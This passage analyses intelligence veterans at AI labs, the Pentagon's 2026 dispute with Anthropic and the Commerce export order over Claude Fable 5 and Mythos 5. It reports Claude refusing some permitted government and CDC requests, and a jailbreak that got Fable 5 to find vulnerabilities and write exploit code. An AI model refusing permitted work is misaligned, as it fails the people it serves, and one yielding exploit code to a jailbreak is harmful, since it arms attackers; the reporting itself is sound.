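Congress tightened the law in March 2022, six months after the Raven settlement, and again that December. The current version, in Title 50 of the US Code, applies to people who held especially sensitive intelligence posts, including contractors. For 30 months after leaving, they may not do security-related work for a foreign government or a company that one controls or largely funds. The bar is permanent for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and Syria. Deliberate violations can bring up to five years in prison.

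The head of the person's former agency can waive either bar for up to five years at a time, if the job would not harm national security. According to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI issues IC Directive 712*, the official reasoning is that some foreign work helps the United States, while other work gives American expertise to governments that may misuse it. This is sensible, since an ally might need help defending its power grid. But the agency can revoke a waiver on 60 days' notice, so a veteran who depends on one has a strong reason to keep the agency happy, and so does the employer.

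The law would probably not have stopped the move to DarkMatter. It would not have covered Gericke, who had been in the military but never in intelligence. Adams had joined CyberPoint by 2010 and Baier by 2012, so their 30 months would probably have run out before they changed employers, and the UAE is not on the permanent list. The law might have delayed their original move to CyberPoint, but Washington had approved that part of the project.

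The Constitution's emoluments clause separately bars military retirees from working for a foreign government without Congress's consent. This affects many intelligence veterans, because about 80 percent of the intelligence workforce is in the Defense Department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Government Employment by Armed Services Retirees*.

Neither rule covers an NSA officer who leaves to join an American AI lab. An officer who joined a foreign AI company, such as Abu Dhabi's G42, would need a waiver only if the work concerned security and was for a foreign government or a company that a foreign government controls or largely funds.

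### Unit 8200 and Shalev Hulio

Israel produces trained hackers more systematically. Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, recruits conscripts at about 18, and many leave in their early twenties with skills that spyware firms want. Bergman and Mazzetti, who investigated the politics of NSO's licences, also reported that nearly all of the company's research team were intelligence veterans, many of them from Unit 8200. Ehud Schneorson, one of Paragon's founders, used to command the unit. Some veterans return for reserve duty, so an engineer could in principle work for a spyware firm one month and for military intelligence the next.

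Even so, the presence of Unit 8200 veterans is weak evidence that the state controls a firm. The unit is very large, and its veterans have founded or staffed much of Israel's technology industry, including companies that sell ordinary firewalls. The seizure of NSO's files and the reversal over the Saudi licence are much better evidence, because both were actions by officials.

Hulio resigned as NSO's chief executive in August 2022. *After Pegasus Was Blacklisted, Its CEO Swore Off Spyware* (Gee, 2024) describes the group of ventures he then moved into. One is Dream Security, an AI company that defends critical infrastructure, which he announced in a video filmed at the Gaza Strip in November 2023. In May 2024 he announced an AI research and training institute at Ben-Gurion University, and he shared the stage with Israel's president at its launch.

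Hulio's connection to a third venture, IntelEye, is disputed. A co-founder of the company, which monitors hidden parts of the internet, reportedly named him as an investor, but another company official told Gee that Hulio was not a shareholder.

Hulio said that with Dream he was leaving the offensive side of the business for the defensive side, but Gee found the same former NSO colleagues recurring across the companies. NSO, Dream and IntelEye all supported the Israeli government's war effort, and Hulio boasted that Pegasus had helped to track down hostages. This goes beyond a shared background, but it doesn't show that the state had pressed the companies to help. Many Israelis volunteered after the Hamas attack of October 2023, and the founders of a security company would be likely to do the same.

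### Former officials at American AI labs

Paul Nakasone probably has the most powerful position of any intelligence veteran at an AI lab. A retired general who led the NSA and US Cyber Command, he joined OpenAI's board in June 2024 and was still on it two years later, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. He also sits on the company's Safety and Security Committee, which can require fixes to a model or delay its release, according to Inside Philanthropy.

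OpenAI (2024) said that Nakasone would help it protect its training computers, model weights and customer data. Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA secrets in 2013, wrote, "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products," and said there was only one reason to put an NSA director on a board (quoted in Roytburg, 2024). But he posted this the morning after the announcement, before Nakasone had had time to influence anything. A company that foreign spies want to steal from also has an obvious second reason to appoint someone who used to run a spy agency.

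In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit parent, appointed Paul Christiano to its board while he still worked for the government. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee and attends meetings of the company's own board without a vote. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. The foundation says that in his government job he will stay out of all matters related to OpenAI and all model evaluations. He is not an intelligence veteran, but his government work has included testing models for capabilities that matter to national security.

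OpenAI also hired two people in 2026 who had worked on policy for the Trump administration. In June it recruited Dean Ball, who had shaped the administration's AI Action Plan, to head a new policy team (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). On 2 November it announced that Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the Army, would take a new post advising it on national security. Part of his job is to help OpenAI's teams understand what security agencies need.

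Anthropic has similar connections. In August 2025 it formed a council of eleven former senators and senior officials to help it find uses for AI in American and allied security (Anthropic (2025)). The first members included Patrick Shanahan, a former acting defence secretary, and former senators Roy Blunt and Jon Tester, according to CDO Magazine (2025). C# Corner's *Anthropic Launches National Security Advisory Council* also lists David S. Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA. CSET's *Advisory Board* names Joel Meyer, a former Homeland Security official, as head of Anthropic's business with civilian federal agencies.

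The council only advises, but Richard Fontaine has a more powerful role. According to Anthropic, he joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects members of the company's board. Fontaine has worked at the National Security Council and the State Department and served on the Pentagon's Defense Policy Board.

People also move from technology firms into the military. In June 2025 the Army swore in four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) lists them as Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, Shyam Sankar of the defence software company Palantir, and Bob McGrew, an adviser at the AI lab Thinking Machines. A year later the Army commissioned three more executives, from outside the leading labs. By then Weil had left OpenAI, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second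 cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026).

The Detachment 201 officers advise on problems such as munitions supply and drone defence. Some of the nearly two dozen people who spoke anonymously to Military.com worried that the officers would be advising a customer of their own companies. DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) reports the Army's response that the officers must disclose their finances and stay out of any matter that affects their financial interests, that they have no part in choosing vendors, and that lawyers review each of their tasks.

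These rules, like Christiano's, protect the government from the company by stopping an executive from steering a contract to his employer. They don't address the opposite risk, that a reserve officer returns to his civilian job and argues for what the Army wants. Companies could write their own rules for that, for example by requiring such an executive to stay out of decisions about which military uses to refuse.

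Contacts in the security agencies may now be more useful to the labs. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, took over the White House's AI portfolio in October 2026. That put the head of the intelligence agencies in charge of broad discussions about domestic technology policy. A lab that wants to know how such an official thinks has good reason to hire people who have worked with one.

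### Do the labs need these people?

There is a strong case that AI labs need intelligence veterans. A lab whose model can find thousands of serious software flaws has to judge which of them a hostile state could use, and how quickly. It also has to keep such a state from stealing the model. Few people outside the intelligence services have had to deal with attackers that capable, so a lab that refused to hire from the services would probably be easier to steal from.

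Veterans can also make a lab more independent. An official who wants a favour may imply that the law requires it, or that a refusal will have terrible consequences. Someone who has dealt with companies on the government's behalf is better placed to tell whether the official is bluffing. A lab without such a person might agree to a request it could have refused, or dismiss one it should have taken seriously.

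The danger is that a veteran may share the official's assumptions so fully that nobody needs to apply pressure. Outsiders would struggle to detect this because the result would look like an ordinary business decision. Evidence of influence would have to be more specific than a CV, such as a request from an official followed by a change of policy, or a director's vote on a matter in which their old agency had a stake. The Hacking Team emails come close to this standard, since they show the company lobbying a general it knew and a ministry then withdrawing its order. The public record on the AI labs so far consists mostly of appointments.

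Anthropic's experience also suggests that such ties offer limited protection. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk in 2026, after it had formed its council and Fontaine had joined the trust. In October Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former national security officials sided with Anthropic against the government, urging a federal appeals court to rehear the company's challenge, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. They argued that Anthropic's position strengthened America's global lead in AI. Because they appealed to the national interest, their support might not extend to a lab that wanted to refuse something they thought the country needed.

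## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

The dispute that led to Anthropic's designation began with one contract clause. US defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. Most of what is known about the negotiations comes from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), an August ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

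Anthropic had already loosened its usual rules for the Pentagon. By January 2026, the rules allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive hacking. They still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself. But Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the models and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

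### "All lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft wording from December until early March.

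Amodei had different reasons for the two refusals. He argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully hold travel, shopping and social media records on millions of people but lack the staff to combine them. A model could do that work, and a promise to stay within the law would not prevent it. He objected to autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. A better model might remove that objection, but it would probably make the surveillance problem worse.

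Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). But Parnell was talking about illegal surveillance, and Amodei was also worried about surveillance that the law may allow. The Pentagon also objected to letting a supplier decide the matter at all.

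Two incidents strengthened this objection. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander would probably hear it as having to ask a company for permission during a mission.

The other incident followed the American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and press reports said the company had raised concerns about the Maduro raid with Palantir. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding.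 Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it took any action against the company, that Anthropic did not object to the contractor's use of Claude.

### Hegseth's deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other federal agency.

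Hegseth said the department might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats make more sense as bargaining tactics, because they are hard to reconcile. As Lin later pointed out, one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as something the country cannot do without.

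The threat to use the Act was arguably more serious for Anthropic's independence than the threat of designation, because a company compelled under the Act has to provide what it refused to sell. A designated company loses customers but can keep its rules. Hegseth chose the designation, so the courts did not have to decide whether the Act allows such an order.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

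At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal", ordered the designation, and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. Read literally, this barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude even for unrelated work such as writing advertisements.

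The negotiations continued even then. On 2 March Michael wrote a memo calling Anthropic a "hostile" party and an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March, the day the company received its formal notice, he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said, "I think we are very close here."

### What the other labs accepted

OpenAI announced its deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Like Google and xAI, it presumably accepted some version of the lawful-use clause, since Hegseth's January memo required it. Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon's other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns and would never hold a veto over the department.

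OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly also agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei called it "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, but he was not a neutral judge, having just lost the same customer to OpenAI. A technical safeguard could in principle restrain the Pentagon more than Anthropic's contract terms did, because it could block requests that Anthropic could not see. Whether it did so would depend on what it blocked and whether the Pentagon could have it removed.

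Some of the rival labs' own staff sided with Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in a personal capacity, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the appeals court ruling that later went against Anthropic. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

### Two laws and two designations

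Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, which is why it has won in one court and lost in another. Section 3252 of Title 10, which dates from 2010, lets him exclude a supplier from national security systems. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the likely culprits as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

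The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader. It covers "any person", not only an adversary, who may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation to disrupt or deny its use. Under both laws, the official must find in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

These powers were mainly intended for foreign threats. Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026) notes that the label typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments. The Jerusalem Post reported that Anthropic was the first American company to receive it publicly under a procurement law aimed at foreign sabotage. There may be earlier undisclosed cases, because Section 3252 lets the Pentagon limit what it discloses.

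Both laws gave Hegseth much less power than he and Trump had claimed in their posts. Section 3252 does not let the Pentagon stop other agencies from using a supplier, or forbid contractors to deal with that supplier on unrelated work. But agencies and companies began acting on the posts immediately. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible. The Treasury dropped Anthropic within a week, and the agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile issued stop-work orders.

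More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the possible consequences of staying with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Its revenue grew quickly that spring, but Lin gave this little weight because she had blocked the measures in March.

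The NSA, a Pentagon agency, was using Mythos despite the blacklisting, though Nextgov reported in June that parts of the agency had lost access to a later model, Mythos 5. That month's export order may have caused the loss, rather than the designation.

### A win in California and a loss in Washington

Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C., on 9 March. In California it challenged the Section 3252 designation and the two social media orders. It had to challenge the designation under the 2018 Act in Washington, because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole power to review such decisions.

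Lin suspended the measures before her court on 26 March. Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* (2026) quotes her as rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that an American company could become a saboteur by expressing disagreement. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon buys AI during a war.

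In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin sided almost entirely with Anthropic. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing. She also found that an open disagreement over contract terms is not sabotage under Section 3252.

She based much of her reasoning on how the Pentagon had reached its decision. Michael wrote the only risk analysis, which was four pages long, one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the result. Michael was the Pentagon's negotiator, and the Pentagon's rules assign this assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. One reason he gave was that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

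Anthropic also rebutted the memo's main technical claim, Michael's warning that the company could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. It gave evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government did not dispute this, and its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. With Pegasus, by contrast, Polish investigators had found that NSO kept exclusive control of part of the system.

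Hours after the ruling, Michael declared that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). He was right despite the ruling, because the case before Lin did not cover the designation under the 2018 Act.

The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Act does not require a bad motive, because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Because Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves through training, he thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future version would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered necessary. He disagreed with Lin on free speech, finding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

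The judges also differed on whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation. In August the D.C. Circuit had faulted the procedure the Pentagon used to label Hesai, a Chinese technology company, a "Chinese military company". Lin relied on that decision and saw no emergency that would excuse the Pentagon from warning Anthropic. Katsas accepted that there was an emergency. He added that any error was harmless, because Anthropic had since made its case and Hegseth had rejected it on 3 June. Calling the error harmless seems generous to the Pentagon, since an official who has already announced a "final" decision on social media is unlikely to reverse it.

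Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the Act covers deceptive and subversive acts but not "honest and upfront enforcement" of a contract. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

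Neither side has clearly won as of early December 2026. Lin's ruling against the government-wide ban, the contractor boycott and the Section 3252 designation still stands, so civilian agencies may buy Claude and defence contractors may use it for their other customers. The designation under the 2018 Act also remains in force. It lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, as Huamani reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

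No decision on the rehearing request had been reported by late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and full courts rarely rehear cases. Appeals over the two rulings could go on for years.

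### Should a supplier set limits on the military?

The government's main argument is that elected officials, rather than suppliers, should decide what the military may do. Voters choose the president, and Congress decides what surveillance and warfare the law allows, but nobody elected Amodei and voters cannot remove him. If a supplier can add its own limits, what the military may do will depend partly on whose software it bought. A different lab might forbid using its model for missile defence, or to help an ally the lab disliked, and the Pentagon would have the same complaint.

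The government also argues that an AI model is different from a missile because its maker trains it to follow certain values. Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution, and the D.C. Circuit noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". In 2025, an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a soldier could not wait for a fix during a battle.

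The Pentagon also cannot avoid the problem by keeping a version it has already tested, because it will need newer models and Anthropic will decide how to train them. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, and in the California case it offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate. But tests could easily miss how a model behaves in rare situations. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

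These are good reasons for the Pentagon not to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Lin called it "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". But they do not explain why the federal housing finance regulator also had to drop Claude, or why a contractor could not use it for civilian work. The government eventually conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's boycott, but by then the boycott had frightened Anthropic's customers.

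The appeal to elected officials is also weaker than it sounds. Section 3252 required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. His letters omitted this, so the legislators who were supposed to check his decision lacked the explanation they needed.

The designation that survived is harder to judge. If the Pentagon had only ended its own contract, it could still have bought software containing Claude from other companies, and keeping Claude out of that software is arguably part of ending the relationship. Lin pointed to ordinary procurement rules on subcontractors, but the rule she cited exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, and Claude may well be one. Still, the Pentagon could have tried to ban Claude in its contracts without calling Anthropic a security risk. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* also observes that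 the Pentagon relied on a rarely used law instead of the normal ways of ending a business relationship.

The majority's reading of the 2018 Act could also cover almost any AI lab. All of them train their models to refuse some requests and will supply new versions that the Pentagon cannot fully predict. Anthropic differed mainly in that it had lost the Pentagon's trust after an argument over contract terms. OpenAI's "safety layer" might fit the majority's definition better than Anthropic's two bans, since a technical safeguard, unlike a contract clause, can stop a model from working.

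Henderson thought the ruling would force whichever lab replaced Anthropic to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and "being designated a national security threat". She is probably right about the incentive, even if the Pentagon never designates another lab. Before it had an American contract, Paragon planned its customer list around what Washington would accept. An AI lab that shares Anthropic's doubts now has good reason to keep quiet about them when it negotiates with the Pentagon.

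## The June 2026 export order and government review of new models

Anthropic's losses from the supply-chain-risk designation were mostly in defence work. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an order that affected far more people, because Anthropic could comply only by switching off its two newest models for everyone.

The company had released those models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier. They share an underlying model. Fable 5, meant for general use, came with strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests resembling hacking attempts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers call a technique for getting around such safeguards a jailbreak.

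### The letter of 12 June

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Amodei that the company needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report. "Foreign person" includes organisations incorporated abroad as well as people, as Harvard Law Review explains. The requirement also covered deemed exports, which are releases to foreign persons inside the United States, so Anthropic had to cut off its foreign staff there from the models.

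Americans could still lawfully use Fable 5, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. The company said the order took effect immediately, while Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, puts the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic suspended both models for all customers. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

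A report by Amazon researchers triggered the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. It is less clear how the report led to the order. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would not confirm or deny this to a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

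Lutnick gave a broader reason in the letter, a copy of which Reuters saw. The Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, describes a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Anthropic said the letter contained no specifics and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

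Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. It found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could reproduce the exploit. If these results are right, a Chinese spy agency would have gained very little from Amazon's technique. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

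The government could reply that the output mattered less than someone getting past the safeguards within three days. Those safeguards were all that separated the public from a very capable hacking tool, and Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. This is a serious worry, but it applies to every frontier model. Anthropic said that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

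Some observers suspected that officials were not really frightened by the model and were continuing their feud with Anthropic over military use, a view included in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Two weeks later, however, the government also held back a model from OpenAI, with which it had no such feud. It made a request to OpenAI rather than issuing an order, as it had to Anthropic, though the government says it had first made a request to Anthropic, which did not take it seriously.

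### An awkward fit with export law

Mayer Brown (2026) sets out the two legal provisions that Lutnick cited. One, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, an export regulation, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching a military-intelligence user in certain countries.

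The second provision is a strange basis for a worldwide order because, as Harvard Law Review points out, it concerns a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to all foreigners, so a Canadian needed the same licence to use Fable 5 as a Russian did. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has fairly regularly sent chip exporters private "is informed" letters about specific customers, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

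The 2018 Act also has its own procedure for identifying emerging technologies. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed it. Their letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026) refers to an interagency review and a public notice. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one for an "is informed" letter.

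It is also uncertain whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it. BIS has classified cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Its definition of a deemed export also leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. According to Harvard Law Review, this precedent weakens any argument based on the risk of copying. Commerce might have had a stronger case if it had put model weights on its control list, but in May 2025 it rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have done so.

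A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

### How the models came back

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable 5 could return "as soon as possible" (InfoQ, 2026). Unnamed people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials. They also said that Amodei took a hands-off role and that this reduced friction (Fortune, 2026).

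On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. The list had more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back before the one with more, though the government knew who would be using it. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

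Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had committed to finding and addressing security risks, working with the government on standards for current and future releases, and reporting malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

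Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If they thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why Fable 5 had to be offline for so long.

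Anthropic's own list of promises is longer than Lutnick's. It will give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and its staff will work beside them. It will also show officials its threat intelligence reports before publication and give the government a significant amount of computing power for research. Some of this continues nearly two years of earlier cooperation, and much of it is probably good for security. But it gives the government a part in what Anthropic researches and discloses, whereas an export order nominally concerns only foreign access.

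Mythos 5 did not go back to everyone who had been due to get it. On 30 June Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government over access for its other partners, including foreign ones, although Commerce had just lifted the licence requirement. Even if the company no longer needed permission, asking was prudent after the previous two and a half weeks.

### The voluntary framework and GPT-5.6

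Ten days before the Anthropic order, President Trump had signed an executive order meant to make such confrontations unnecessary. That order had nearly fallen through in May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. Sacks had phoned the president that morning and reportedly passed on an industry concern that voluntary review could turn into licensing.

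*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) cut the review window from 90 days in the draft to 30. It gave agencies 60 days to design a framework under which a lab could ask whether a model in development was a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities. The lab could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early.

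The 30-day period comes before the lab gives the model to its other trusted partners, although press accounts often describe it as 30 days before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

The disclaimer in Section 3(c) of the order means only that the section itself does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Lutnick acted under export law, so his letter did not contradict the disclaimer, though it changed how labs would read it.

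OpenAI soon had to decide whether to comply with the voluntary arrangement. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to "a small group of trusted partners", saying the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, collected these statements in an August article.

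Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the partner list. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as vetted by the federal government, and Semafor calls them government-approved. OpenAI said only that it had told the government who was taking part. Officials may have been able to reject partners, or they may just have been kept informed. OpenAI complained that the government's reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios.

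Neither model went through the framework, because agencies had not yet finished designing it. The government instead shaped the releases through an export order on Anthropic and an informal request to OpenAI. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* is imprecise in saying that the government used the voluntary system to shape both.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, and several senators wrote to ask for details. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

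### Is this licensing?

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, describes a new "de facto" government licensing system for frontier models (Conner, 2026). He asks which models the framework covers, who is allowed to see it, and whether it prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

Conner had made the full argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that officials were by then deciding what standards a model had to meet, who could have early access and when the public could use it, without explicit authority from Congress. OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after watching Anthropic lose its best models.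 In Conner's view, a programme is voluntary "in name only" when the government punishes companies that turn it down.

A right-leaning think tank has made the same complaint as the president's opponents. On 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Kessler more or less supported that criticism when a congressman asked him what would make the next lab come forward. According to S&P Global, he replied that the labs now understood that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread.

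There is still a decent case against calling this licensing. Under a licensing law, nobody may sell a product until the government approves it. An American lab can lawfully release a model without asking anyone, and officials who want to stop it must then find a legal basis for doing so. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* concludes that the executive order expands voluntary oversight but stops short of formal licensing or preclearance. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* also presents the order as mild. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the May draft was about as modest as a federal response could be.

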